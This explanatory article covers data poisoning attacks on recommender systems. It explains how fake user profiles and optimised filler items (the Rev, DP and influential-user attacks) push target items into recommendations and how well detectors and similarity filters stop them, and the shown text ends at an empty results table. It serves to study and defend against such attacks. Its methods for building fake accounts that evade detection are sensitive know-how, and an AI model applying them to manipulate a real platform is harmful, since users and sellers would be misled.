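# Why recommender defences that stop random fake profiles can fail against influence-based and optimised attacks

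## How fake users poison a recommender, and how attacks choose their filler items

A recommender system ranks a website's items (films, products, news stories) separately for each user and shows that user the top of the ranking. Most such systems learn the ranking from what people have already rated, bought or clicked, and anyone who can open an account can add to that record. A seller can register a batch of fake users and have them all rate one product highly, so that the system learns to rank it higher. Researchers call this a poisoning attack, because it changes the data on which a model trains; an older name is shilling. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), cites a 2018 BBC report that false comments on review sites could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers.

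The item the attacker wants to promote is the target item. A fake user who rates only the target shows no taste in common with real users, so each fake user also rates other items, called filler items, to link the target to real users' tastes. An attacker can pick fillers at random, pick popular ones, or compute which ones to use. The choice matters to the defender because attacks with random fillers are the easiest to simulate, and therefore the easiest to tune a defence on.

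### How a recommender turns ratings into scores

Collaborative filtering is the family of methods that predicts a user's preferences from past behaviour alone, without descriptions of the items. Its standard form is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out after the Netflix Prize competition. The model gives every user $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and every item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. These lists are embeddings. One entry might come to track how serious a film is, and the matching entry for a user how much that user likes serious films, though nobody assigns these meanings in advance. The predicted rating is the inner product of the two lists:

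$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Training looks for the embeddings that minimise the squared error over all known ratings, plus a penalty on large numbers that keeps the model from memorising its data:

$$\min_{p,q} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

One common way to do this is stochastic gradient descent. For each rating in turn, it computes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u$ and adds $\gamma(e_{ui}\,p_u - \lambda q_i)$ to the item's embedding $q_i$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size. It updates the user's embedding $p_u$ the same way, with $p_u$ and $q_i$ swapped.

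The whole attack is already visible in that update. Suppose a fake user $f$ gives the target $t$ five stars and the model had predicted two. The error is positive, so the target's embedding moves towards $p_f$. Leaving aside the small penalty term, the target's score for a real user $u$ then changes by

$$\gamma\, e_{ft}\, (p_f^{\top} p_u)$$

The target's score now rises for real users whose embeddings point the same way as the fake user's, stays the same for those at right angles, and drops for those pointing the opposite way. The direction of $p_f$ depends on the other items the fake user rated, because each of those ratings pulls $p_f$ towards that item's embedding. These fillers therefore determine which real users' scores for the target rise when the fake user rates it.

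Two experiments are consistent with this explanation. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, tested four attacks without requiring the fake users to rate the target. Three of them, including one with random fillers, had practically no effect, because fillers alone do not direct the attack at any particular item. The fourth, their own, still worked, but its selection procedure could pick the target as one of the rated items. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tuned fake users on a model that scores by inner product and found that these users also worked against a model that scores by distance between embeddings. They concluded that the fake users move the target closer to real users in the embedding space, which raises its score in both models.

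Papers on defences often use two later designs. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) replaced the squared error with a loss on pairs of items, which trains the model to rank an item the user has interacted with above one the user has not. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) kept the inner product as the score but built each embedding from normalised sums of its neighbours' embeddings in the graph linking users to the items they have used.

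### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack by the target hit ratio, which is the share of real users whose top-$k$ recommendations contain the target item. A higher ratio means a more successful attack. Tests often use unpopular targets, whose ratio is close to zero before the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that some papers therefore report only the ratio after the attack.

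Hit ratios from different papers can rarely be compared directly. Huang and colleagues count a hit when one target appears in a list of ten. Tang and colleagues promote five targets together and count a hit when any of them appears in a list of fifty, which is much easier to achieve.

The attack budget has two parts, the number of fake users and the number of items each may rate. Papers usually give the number of fake users as a percentage of real users, often 1% and seldom above 5%. The number of items has a cap because most people rate few items, so an account with hundreds of ratings stands out. Huang and colleagues allow 30 fillers per fake user by default.

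A third variable is how much the attacker knows. An attacker in the strongest position knows the ratings, the model's design and its training settings. A more realistic attacker knows only the ratings, which are public on sites such as Amazon and Yelp and can be crawled. This attacker trains a private substitute, called the surrogate model, tunes the fake users against it, and hopes that these users also work on the victim model, which is the real recommender trained on the poisoned data. In the weakest setting, the attacker has only part of the ratings.

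### Fillers chosen by a fixed rule

The early attacks needed no surrogate. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, trace the random and average attacks to a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl, *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. Both attacks give the target a high rating and pick the fillers at random, but they rate the fillers differently. A random attack gives them ratings scattered around the average of all ratings in the system, while an average attack rates each filler close to its own average, so the attacker has to look those averages up. If the data are clicks rather than star ratings, there is no rating to choose, so the two attacks are the same.

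A bandwagon attack uses popular items as fillers. Many real users have rated these items, so the fake user resembles many of them. In practice, the difference from random fillers can be slight. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, only 3 of the 30 fillers were drawn from the most popular tenth of the catalogue, and the rest were random. Unsurprisingly, its results hardly differed from those of the random attack.

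Random filler items make fake users distinguishable from real ones, because real people mostly rate well-known items, whereas random picks come from anywhere in the catalogue. Tang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of fake users with random fillers and found that they formed a separate cluster. A defender can train a filter to detect such accounts from these differences.

### Fillers chosen by optimisation

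An optimised attack treats the fake profiles as unknowns and solves for them. The difficulty is that the attacker cares about the recommendations after the system has trained on the fake data, so every candidate set of profiles implies a different trained model. That makes it a two-level problem. Write $X$ for the real data, $\hat X$ for the fake data, $\theta$ for the model's parameters (here the embeddings), and $R_\theta$ for its predictions for real users:

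$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*\ \text{minimises}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, X\cup\hat X)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on the mixed data. The outer one picks the fake data that leave the trained model in the state the attacker wants. The adversarial loss $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ stands in for the hit ratio, which moves in jumps and so gives no usable gradient. Tang and colleagues use

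$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{u} \log \frac{\exp(r_{ut})}{\sum_i \exp(r_{ui})}$$

which shrinks as the target's score outgrows the scores of all other items for real users.

An attacker can't try every possible set of fake profiles. With 131 fake users and 14,000 items, each either clicked or not, there are about 2 to the power of 1.8 million combinations. Attackers therefore approximate, and attacks differ in how they do it. The influential-user attack concentrates on the genuine users whose data most affect predictions for the target. Two other attacks are common in tests of defences.

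#### The Rev attack: a gradient through retraining

Tang and colleagues start from the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the fake data. By the chain rule it has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\hat X} \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X} + \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

The first part is the effect of changing the fake data while the trained parameters stay frozen. The second is the effect that passes through retraining, where changing the fake data changes the embeddings and therefore the recommendations. For matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent, the first part is exactly zero, because a real user's score is the product of two embeddings and the fake data do not appear in that product. The attacker's whole effect therefore comes from the second part,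 which four earlier attacks had left out, according to Tang and colleagues.

Some of those earlier attacks still got a usable gradient by choosing models in which the first part is not zero. One such model is matrix factorisation solved by alternating least squares, which fixes the user embeddings and then solves for the item embeddings with an explicit formula. The fake ratings appear in that formula, so it has a derivative with respect to them. But that derivative treats the user embeddings as constants, although retraining would change them too.

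Tang and colleagues' method, which later work calls the Rev attack, restores the missing part of the gradient by unrolling the surrogate's training, a series of small updates that software can differentiate. The attacker stores the parameters after every update, computes the adversarial loss at the end, and works backwards through the updates to add up how much each fake click contributed to that loss. The attacker then takes a gradient step on the fake data, uses a threshold to turn the resulting fractions back into clicks and non-clicks, and retrains the surrogate from scratch.

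Unrolling more updates takes more memory and time, so in practice the attacker unrolls only the last few. In a small synthetic test with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, the target hit ratio was 0.568 when the attacker unrolled all 100 updates and still 0.368 when it unrolled only about 5.

Tang and colleagues tested the attack on real check-ins from 13,100 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing network, with a budget of 1%. When the victim was the same kind of model as the surrogate, the attack raised the hit ratio from 10.14% to 14.05% for very popular targets, and from 0.05% to 1.83% for targets in the less popular half of the catalogue. Random fillers sometimes worked as well, but their effect was inconsistent across victim models.

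The restored term may explain less of this than the derivation suggests. The unrolled attack on matrix factorisation mostly beat the older least-squares version, but the two differ in how they train the surrogate as well as in the gradient. A cleaner comparison used a single surrogate, an autoencoder neural network, with and without unrolling. Unrolling helped on the synthetic data but mostly did not help on Gowalla.

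The fake users were also harder to distinguish from real ones. Their filler items were about as popular as the items real users chose, and they did not form a cluster in the surrogate model's embedding space. They did look suspicious in a different model's embedding space, which gives defenders a possible way to detect them.

#### The DP attack: asking a poisoned model for fillers

Huang and colleagues judged repeated retraining and differentiation too slow for attacking deep recommenders. Their data poisoning (DP) attack avoids differentiating through the retraining process. Because a trained model gives high scores to items that a user has rated, the attacker builds a model in which the attack has already succeeded and uses the items it predicts for the fake user as fillers.

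The attacker adds fake users one at a time:

1. Register a new fake user with a single top rating, on the target.
2. Train a copy of the recommender, the "poison model", on all the data so far in the ordinary way.
3. Train it further with an added term in the loss. For each real user who has not rated the target, this term compares the target's score with the lowest score in that user's recommendation list, and it shrinks as the target overtakes that item. The ordinary loss stays in place so that the model remains a believable recommender.
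4. Read off the poison model's predicted scores for the fake user, multiply each by that item's selection weight, and take the highest-scoring items as fillers.
5. Cut the selection weights of the chosen items, for example by a tenth, so that the next fake user gets a different mix.

The attack draws its filler ratings from normal distributions fitted to the real ratings, so that the fake ratings look ordinary. Huang and colleagues tested it on a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They compared the attack with the random and bandwagon attacks and an older attack optimised for plain matrix factorisation. The table gives hit ratios for target items in top-ten lists, with fake users equal to 5% of real users and an attacker who has full knowledge.

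| Attack | MovieLens-100K, random targets | MovieLens-100K, unpopular targets | Last.fm, random targets | Last.fm, unpopular targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| Random | 0.78% | 0.25% | 2.16% | 1.18% |
| Bandwagon | 0.81% | 0.24% | 1.76% | 0.94% |
| Matrix-factorisation attack | 0.90% | 0.33% | 2.10% | 1.18% |
| DP | 1.51% | 2.06% | 2.43% | 1.61% |

The DP attack performs best in every column, but its margin varies widely. It does about eight times as well as random fillers for unpopular films, but only about an eighth better for randomly chosen musicians on Last.fm. The absolute numbers are small. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, so a hit ratio of 2.06% means that about 47 fake accounts got an unpopular film recommended to about 19 real users.

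Optimised attacks do not always beat random fillers. On the larger MovieLens-1M data, with randomly chosen targets, the matrix-factorisation attack reached 0.60%, against 0.69% for random fillers. It had been tuned for a simpler kind of model than the one it was used against. When the attacker could see only 30% of the ratings, its result fell to 0.40%, while the DP attack fell from 0.99% to 0.92%. Random fillers stayed at 0.69% because they require no knowledge of the ratings.

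### Three kinds of defence

Zhang and colleagues sort the defences against such attacks into three families. The first detects suspicious accounts and removes them or gives them less weight in training. The second leaves the accounts in and trains the model to withstand them, mostly through adversarial training, which exposes the model to deliberately harmful changes in its parameters or data. The third and smallest family tries to prove a limit on how much an attacker with a stated budget can change the output.

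For the first family, Huang and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by training a separate detector for each attack, on 300 real users and 300 fake ones made by that attack. The detectors used statistics such as how far a user's ratings stray from the average. On MovieLens-100K, the detector for random fillers missed at most 2% of the fake users. The detector for the DP attack missed 23% to 38%, depending on the budget, and wrongly flagged about 13% of real users. With a 5% budget, the DP attack still reached a hit ratio of 0.67% after flagged users were removed, while random fillers ended at 0.20%, below the level with no attack. With a 1% budget, both ended at 0.29%.

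That detector had at least been trained on examples of the attack it was meant to catch. A defender may have only simulations of simple attacks to practise on, and published comparisons often test only simple attacks too. In a version of their survey revised in 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared defences using only one poisoning attack, the bandwagon attack. Stopping fake users whose fillers are random, or nearly so, may not show how well a defence will work against computed fillers.

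## The influential-user attack and a detector trained to catch it

The influential-user attack aims at the genuine users whose ratings most affect predictions for the target item. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) designed it for matrix factorisation on star ratings in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. They also trained a detector on the attack's fake users and measured how much of the attack's effect remained after detection.

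The attacker wants to find whole-number ratings that put the target on the most top-ten lists, using at most $n$ fillers per fake user. This problem is NP-hard in general, so Fang and colleagues approximate the solution. They build the fake users one at a time, let ratings take any value between zero and the maximum during the optimisation, and replace the hit ratio with a smooth function.

### A smooth stand-in for the hit ratio

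Write $w$ for the fake user's ratings and $\Gamma_u$ for the list of items that the recommender shows to real user $u$. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal L(w)=\sum_{u}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})+\eta\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when a listed item outscores the target and close to 0 when the target outscores the item, so the double sum roughly counts the listed items that still outscore the target. With $b=0.01$, the value used in the experiments, an item 0.05 stars ahead of the target adds 0.993 to the count, and one 0.05 stars behind adds 0.007. The target only has to outscore the last item to get onto a list, but the loss keeps falling as the target climbs further. The last term penalises the total of the fake user's ratings, so that most of them stay small and a few stand out.

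This function is so steep that its slope is 25 when the two scores tie but only about 0.005 when the target is a tenth of a star behind. Users for whom the target is well behind therefore add almost nothing to the gradient, even before the attacker chooses which users to aim at.

### Finding the influential users

Fang and colleagues then restrict the sum to a subset $S$ of the 400 real users who most influenced the target's predicted ratings before the attack. They expected this to help because they had seen evidence from other areas of machine learning that dropping uninformative training examples can improve a model.

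Attackers find influential users with influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example were missing. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to robust statistics in the early 1970s. Defenders can use the same tool to simulate harmful users to train a detector.

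Suppose that user $k$ has rated item $j$, and that the data hold $|\mathcal E|$ ratings, each with weight $1/|\mathcal E|$ in the training loss. Removing the rating means lowering its weight by $1/|\mathcal E|$. Instead of retraining with the lower weight, one calculates how fast the trained model changes as the weight starts to move, and extrapolates in a straight line. For the predicted rating that user $o$ would give the target, the estimated change is

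$$\Phi \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\,\nabla_\theta \hat r_{ot}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_{kj}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_{kj}$ is the pull of this one rating on the embeddings. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the embeddings in each direction. Multiplying the pull by the inverse of $H$ gives how far the embeddings move, which is farther in directions that few other ratings constrain. The remaining gradient converts that movement into a change in the predicted rating.

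The Yelp data in the experiments have 36,763 users and items combined, each represented by 64 numbers. That makes about 2.35 million parameters, so the full Hessian $H$ would have over five trillion entries. In practice, software solves for the product of the inverse and a vector without building the matrix. $H$ also has no exact inverse, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged, which makes the loss flat in those directions. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ fixes this, and does little harm because the predictions don't change in those directions either.

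Fang and colleagues define $\pi(k,t)$, the influence of user $k$ on target $t$, as the sum of the absolute value of $\Phi$ over all real users $o$ and all of user $k$'s ratings. Because of the absolute values, a user whose ratings demote the target counts as much as one whose ratings promote it.

### A plain sum, and what it leaves out

For a set of users, Fang and colleagues define influence as

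$$F(S,t)=\sum_{k\in S}\pi(k,t)$$

$F$ is a plain sum, so the best set of 400 users is the 400 with the highest individual scores. Greedy selection, which takes the highest-scoring remaining user each time, finds this set exactly. The paper instead describes finding the best set of a given size as NP-hard and gives an approximation guarantee that isn't needed. It proves that $F$ is submodular, which means that adding a user to a larger set never helps more than adding the same user to a smaller one, and concludes that greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

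The approximation comes from the definition, which ignores interactions between users. When two people with the same taste have both rated the target, removing one barely changes the predictions because the other's ratings remain, but removing both can change them a lot. Adding up the two small individual effects would then underestimate the combined effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out how large the error can be in ordinary linear regression. Suppose the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point, each with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point determines its own prediction. Removing all the copies has

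$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For two copies with leverage 0.3 that is 3.5 times, not twice. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two points together changes less than removing one of them. Hu and colleagues proved that greedy selection on fixed individual scores can miss the most influential set for either reason, and that rescoring the remaining points after each removal partly fixes the problem. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, make the same point about the source of the error: additivity comes from the straight-line extrapolation and is not a property of retraining. When they added a term for each pair of examples, their estimates followed actual retraining more closely in all six of their tests.

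In practice the plain sum may still rank groups well. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training points, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group. The rank correlation between the summed influence and the actual effect was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums were often far too small, but an attacker only needs the ranking. The 400 influential users are also within the range of group sizes tested, at 4.5% of the users in the Amazon data and 3.5% in the Yelp data. However, the models tested were logistic regressions, whose training loss has a single minimum, and this isn't guaranteed for matrix factorisation.

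Influence functions estimate what would happen if these users' ratings were removed, but the attacker wants to get the target onto their lists. The derivation doesn't show that the users who most affect the target's predictions are also the easiest to influence in this way. Overlap between influential users may not be a drawback, since one fake user might get the target onto the lists of two near-identical people at once. The experiments have to test whether aiming at influential users helps.

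### Fake users who imitate influential people

The influential users in this attack are genuine, and the attacker neither controls their accounts nor copies their profiles. In the older, similarly named "power user" attack, the fake users imitate influential users.

Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, tried three ways to find power users in film and music ratings. One counted how many other users had a person among their most similar users, one added up the person's similarity to everyone else, and one counted the person's ratings. In his early tests, he took the profiles of real power users and added a top rating for the target item. As few as 5 to 10 of these profiles were enough to get a new item onto many users' lists in a recommender based on matrix factorisation.

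Seminario then built synthetic profiles, which he called "evil twins", from statistics on how many items the real power users rated, how popular those items were, and what ratings they gave. He replaced the top 50 power users in a 943-user dataset with 50 synthetic ones and ran the selection again. Selecting by number of ratings picked out 83% of the synthetic users, and selecting by number of neighbours picked out 70%. Selecting by total similarity picked out only 32%, so most of the imitations had not become influential by that measure.

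These profiles are much bigger than the ones in the influential-user attack. Imitations of the users with the most ratings had 395 fillers on average, compared with 20 per fake user in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Power users are also influential whatever the target is, whereas Fang and colleagues calculate a separate list of influential users for each target.

### From influential users to a fake profile

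With $S$ chosen, the attacker adjusts the fake ratings to lower the loss over those users, and for this needs to know how each fake rating moves the trained embeddings. When training has finished, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and this condition ties each item's embedding to the ratings the item has received. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial w_i}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}p_u p_u^{\top}+z z^{\top}\Big)^{-1}z$$

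where $z$ is the fake user's embedding. Every real user who has rated the item adds a term inside the brackets, which makes the inverse smaller. A fake rating therefore moves an item with few real ratings much further than a popular one.

This is the least-squares shortcut that treats real users' embeddings as constants. The formula also covers only the item that received the rating, so it leaves out a filler's effect on $z$ and, through $z$, on the target. That effect is the main reason for using fillers, and Tang and colleagues' unrolled attack includes it.

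For each fake user, the whole procedure is:

1. Optimise the ratings $w$ against the loss over the influential users.
2. Take the $n$ items with the largest values in $w$ as the fillers.
3. Give the target the maximum rating.
4. Throw away the optimised filler ratings, and draw new ones from a normal distribution with each item's own mean and variance among real users.
5. Add the fake user to the data and start on the next one.

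After step 4, only the choice of items still reflects the optimisation. The filler ratings are generated in the same way as in the average attack described in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024). This gives the attacker less control, but it makes the individual ratings look ordinary.

Fang and colleagues compared their attack with two from *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016). The first, projected gradient ascent (PGA), is almost the reverse of the influential-user attack. It picks filler items uniformly at random, then tunes their ratings by gradient. The second, SGLD, uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts with ratings drawn from each item's normal distribution and takes noisy gradient steps that balance the attacker's goal against staying close to those distributions. It then keeps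 the items with the largest ratings in absolute value. Li and colleagues used a t-test to compare the items that fake and real users had rated. The test distinguished PGA's fake users from real ones ($p<0.05$) but not SGLD's ($p$ around 0.7). Both attacks raise predicted ratings without accounting for what else is on a user's list.

### An illustration in two dimensions

A toy example shows why the direction and length of $z$ matter. It holds $z$ fixed, whereas in real training the fake user's ratings would determine it. Let the regularisation $\lambda$ be 1. One genuine user, with embedding $(1,0)$, has given the target 1 star, and one fake user gives it 5. The attacker wants to win over another real user, whose embedding is $(0,1)$. The target's embedding is then

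$$q_t=\left(I+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+zz^{\top}\right)^{-1}\left[1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+5z\right]$$

Without the fake user, $q_t$ is $(0.5, 0)$, so the predicted rating for the user at $(0,1)$ is 0. If the fake user's embedding is also $(0,1)$, $q_t$ moves to $(0.5, 2.5)$ and the prediction rises to 2.5. With an unfocused embedding of $(0.1, 0.1)$, $q_t$ moves to about $(0.74, 0.49)$ and the prediction rises to about 0.49. Each star from the fake user adds half a point to the prediction with the focused embedding and about a tenth of a point with the unfocused one. The unfocused fake user also raises the predicted rating for the genuine rater, which doesn't help the attacker.

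Most of that difference comes from the embedding's length rather than its direction. An embedding of length one pointing diagonally, at about $(0.71, 0.71)$, would raise the prediction to 1.88. Randomly picked fillers can cause both problems because they pull $z$ in different directions and their effects partly cancel out.

### Tests on Amazon Music and Yelp

The Amazon Digital Music data have 8,844 users, 15,442 items and 88,639 ratings, and the Yelp data have 11,534 users, 25,229 items and 504,713 ratings. In the main tests, the attacker knew all the ratings and the model's settings, and each fake user rated 20 filler items. Fang and colleagues averaged the hit ratio in top-ten lists over ten randomly chosen target items.

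They ran their own attack in three versions: one aimed at all real users, one at 400 random real users and one at the 400 most influential. Then they repeated the tests with a detector. Each cell in the table gives the hit ratio without the detector, then the hit ratio after the detector had removed the accounts it flagged. The percentages at the top are the number of fake users relative to real ones.

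| Attack | Music, 0.5% | Music, 3% | Yelp, 0.5% | Yelp, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| PGA | 9.5% → 0.4% | 36.8% → 22.8% | 16.2% → 0.6% | 49.2% → 33.0% |
| SGLD | 10.2% → 1.5% | 35.9% → 26.3% | 17.6% → 2.8% | 51.3% → 36.7% |
| Aimed at 400 random users | 9.4% → 1.4% | 35.1% → 26.8% | 16.5% → 2.7% | 49.2% → 36.7% |
| Aimed at all users | 13.6% → 3.0% | 40.2% → 28.5% | 23.0% → 4.3% | 53.2% → 39.5% |
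| Aimed at 400 influential users | 15.2% → 3.4% | 41.7% → 29.9% | 22.6% → 4.7% | 54.3% → 39.7% |

These hit ratios are far higher than the 1% to 2% that Huang and colleagues reached on MovieLens-100K. One likely reason is that the average item in the Music data has fewer than six ratings, while a 3% attack adds about 265 accounts that all give the target the top rating. On MovieLens-100K, the average film has about 59 ratings, and Huang and colleagues' largest attack added 47 accounts. The fake users on Music far outnumber the real people who have rated the target, so even PGA, with its random fillers, does well.

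#### How much comes from the influential users

On Music at 3%, aiming at influential users beats PGA by about five percentage points. The version aimed at all users already beats PGA by more than three points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on influence functions. Aiming at influential users adds another 1.6 points on Music, but on Yelp at 0.5% it does slightly worse than aiming at all users. The tables don't show how much the results vary across the ten targets, so differences this small could be chance.

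The attacker's choice of 400 users matters. Targeting 400 random users works no better than PGA on Music and about as well on Yelp, while targeting the 400 influential users loses little or nothing compared with targeting everyone. The influence calculation therefore finds a few hundred users who can stand in for the whole user base as targets.

Fang and colleagues also tried keeping all the users and weighting each one by influence. This takes more computation but did better than selecting 400 users in nine of ten comparisons, usually by about a percentage point or less. They also added the selection of influential users to an existing attack on a different kind of recommender, which ranks items by random walks on the graph of users and items. The hit ratio rose in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small amounts. On Music at 3%, it went from 29.5% to 30.7%.

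The advantage over PGA is proportionally largest at the smallest budget. With 0.3% fake users on Music, about 27 accounts, the influential-user attack reached 5.4% and PGA only 1.1%. Aiming at all users reached 5.0%, however, so even at this budget most of the advantage over PGA comes from something other than targeting influential users. Small budgets are the realistic ones for big platforms. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *IndirectAD* that 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts. Their own attack, which first promotes an easier item and pairs the target with it, had a measurable effect with 0.05%, or 500 accounts on such a platform.

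The attack also worked when the attacker knew less. Fang and colleagues gave the attacker only part of the ratings, starting with those closest to the target in the graph of users and items, and hid the length of the embeddings. The attack weakened as the attacker saw fewer ratings but still beat SGLD, and guessing the wrong embedding length made little difference.

#### How much the detector catches

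The detector is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Like Huang and colleagues' detectors, it relies on statistics of each user's ratings, and it uses six of them. Fang and colleagues trained a separate SVM for each attack, on 800 fake users made by that attack and 800 real users. The attacks themselves each contained fewer than 800 fake users.

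Even so, the detectors missed a large share of the fake users. On Music at a 3% budget, they cut PGA's hit ratio from 36.8% to 22.8% and the influential-user attack's from 41.7% to 29.9%, which widened the gap from about five points to seven. The results don't show that aiming at influential users makes an attack harder to detect. The influential-user attack kept 72% of its hit ratio, but SGLD, which imitates normal ratings without selecting for influence, kept 73%, and the version aimed at random users kept 76%. PGA, whose ratings don't look ordinary, kept only 62%. At this budget, the other attacks seem to evade detection because their ratings look ordinary, while better targeting makes the influential-user attack stronger before detection.

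At 0.5%, by contrast, the influential-user attack kept 22% of its hit ratio on Music, against 14% for SGLD and less than 5% for PGA, and the order was the same on Yelp. Its fake users may have been harder to catch, or the attack may have kept more of its effect because it was stronger to begin with. At small budgets, the hit ratio climbs steeply with the number of fake users. On Music, PGA goes from 1.1% to 9.5% when the budget rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Losing the same fraction of accounts can therefore eliminate a weak attack's effect but leave a stronger attack with some. At 0.3% on Music, SGLD kept more of its hit ratio than the influential-user attack did, 46% against 37%.

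The detector cut the influential-user attack's hit ratio from 15.2% to 3.4% on Music at 0.5%, and from 22.6% to 4.7% on Yelp. But 3.4% is still about 30 times the hit ratio with the same kind of filter and no attack. At 3%, the target still appeared on the lists of three in ten Music users after filtering.

Fang and colleagues did not include a purely random attack in these tables. PGA comes closest, since it chooses filler items at random, but it tunes their ratings with a gradient. The results therefore show that a detector can do worse against the influential-user attack than against a half-random one, even after training on examples of each. They do not measure the difference between the influential-user attack and the simple random attack on which defenders often practise. Li and colleagues found that PGA and SGLD beat fake users with random items and random ratings, but they tested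 this on MovieLens, with no detector removing accounts. Later papers on defences, including *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) and *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, tested the influential-user attack alongside the random and average attacks.

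## Filters and detectors tuned on random fillers

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether a defence prepared for random fillers also works against other attacks. They trained their detectors on fake users from the random attack, then tested these detectors and several other defences against the random, bandwagon, DP and Rev attacks.

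In each test, the attacker promotes five unpopular items by adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, or about 300 accounts on each of the two main datasets, the Gowalla check-ins and the Yelp2018 business data. The attacker doesn't know the design or parameters of the victim model, which is either matrix factorisation or LightGCN. The hit ratio is the percentage of users whose top fifty recommendations include a given target, averaged over the five targets. It is 0.000% without an attack and remains small under attack. On Yelp2018, which has 31,668 users, a ratio of 1% means that each target reached about 317 people on average.

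### How the similarity filter works

One of the defences, StDenoise, removes individual interactions rather than whole accounts. Zhang and colleagues took it from two earlier papers. In *Learning to Denoise Unreliable Interactions for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) discard the interactions most likely to be noise and weight the rest by reliability. In *Towards Robust Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering via Structure Denoising and Embedding Perturbation*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) use a single score for both steps. They assume that people who use the same item tend to resemble each other, so an accidental click should stand out.

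Write $N_i$ for the users who have used item $i$, and $N_u$ for the items that user $u$ has used. The method represents an item by the users who chose it, and a user by those items:

$$e_i^{(1)}=\sum_{u\in N_i}\frac{e_u}{\sqrt{|N_i||N_u|}},\qquad e_u^{(2)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{e_i^{(1)}}{\sqrt{|N_u||N_i|}}$$

The score for an interaction is the cosine similarity of the two, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

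$$c_{ui}=\tfrac12\left(1+\cos(e_u^{(2)},e_i^{(1)})\right)$$

If the score is below a threshold, the filter deletes the interaction. Otherwise it keeps the interaction and weights it by the score. Zhang and colleagues describe their version more simply, as a comparison of the user's embedding with the item's.

A simplified calculation shows why random fillers are easy to filter out. Suppose a user has $n$ items, all with representations of the same length and weight, and any two of them have cosine similarity $\rho$. The user's representation is their sum, and its cosine similarity to each item is

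$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For $n=49$, about the average for a Yelp2018 user, the cosine is 1/7 and the score is 0.57 if the items have nothing in common ($\rho=0$). If they reflect a consistent taste, with $\rho=0.5$, the cosine is 5/7 and the score is 0.86. A threshold of 0.6, within the range that Ye and colleagues tried, would delete all the random fillers and keep all the consistent ones. A fake user without fillers no longer links the target to real users' tastes.

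Ye and colleagues tested their method only on random noise. They gave real users extra interactions with randomly picked items, equal to 10% or 20% of the training data. With 20% noise, LightGCN lost more than a fifth of its ranking quality on three of four datasets, while their method generally lost less than 3%. However, StDenoise is only the filter from their method, which also perturbs the embeddings during training, and they found that the perturbation contributed more to robustness than the filter did.

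### What happens when the fillers are not random

The table gives the target hit ratio in percent, before and after Zhang and colleagues added StDenoise to the victim model.

| Victim model and data | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
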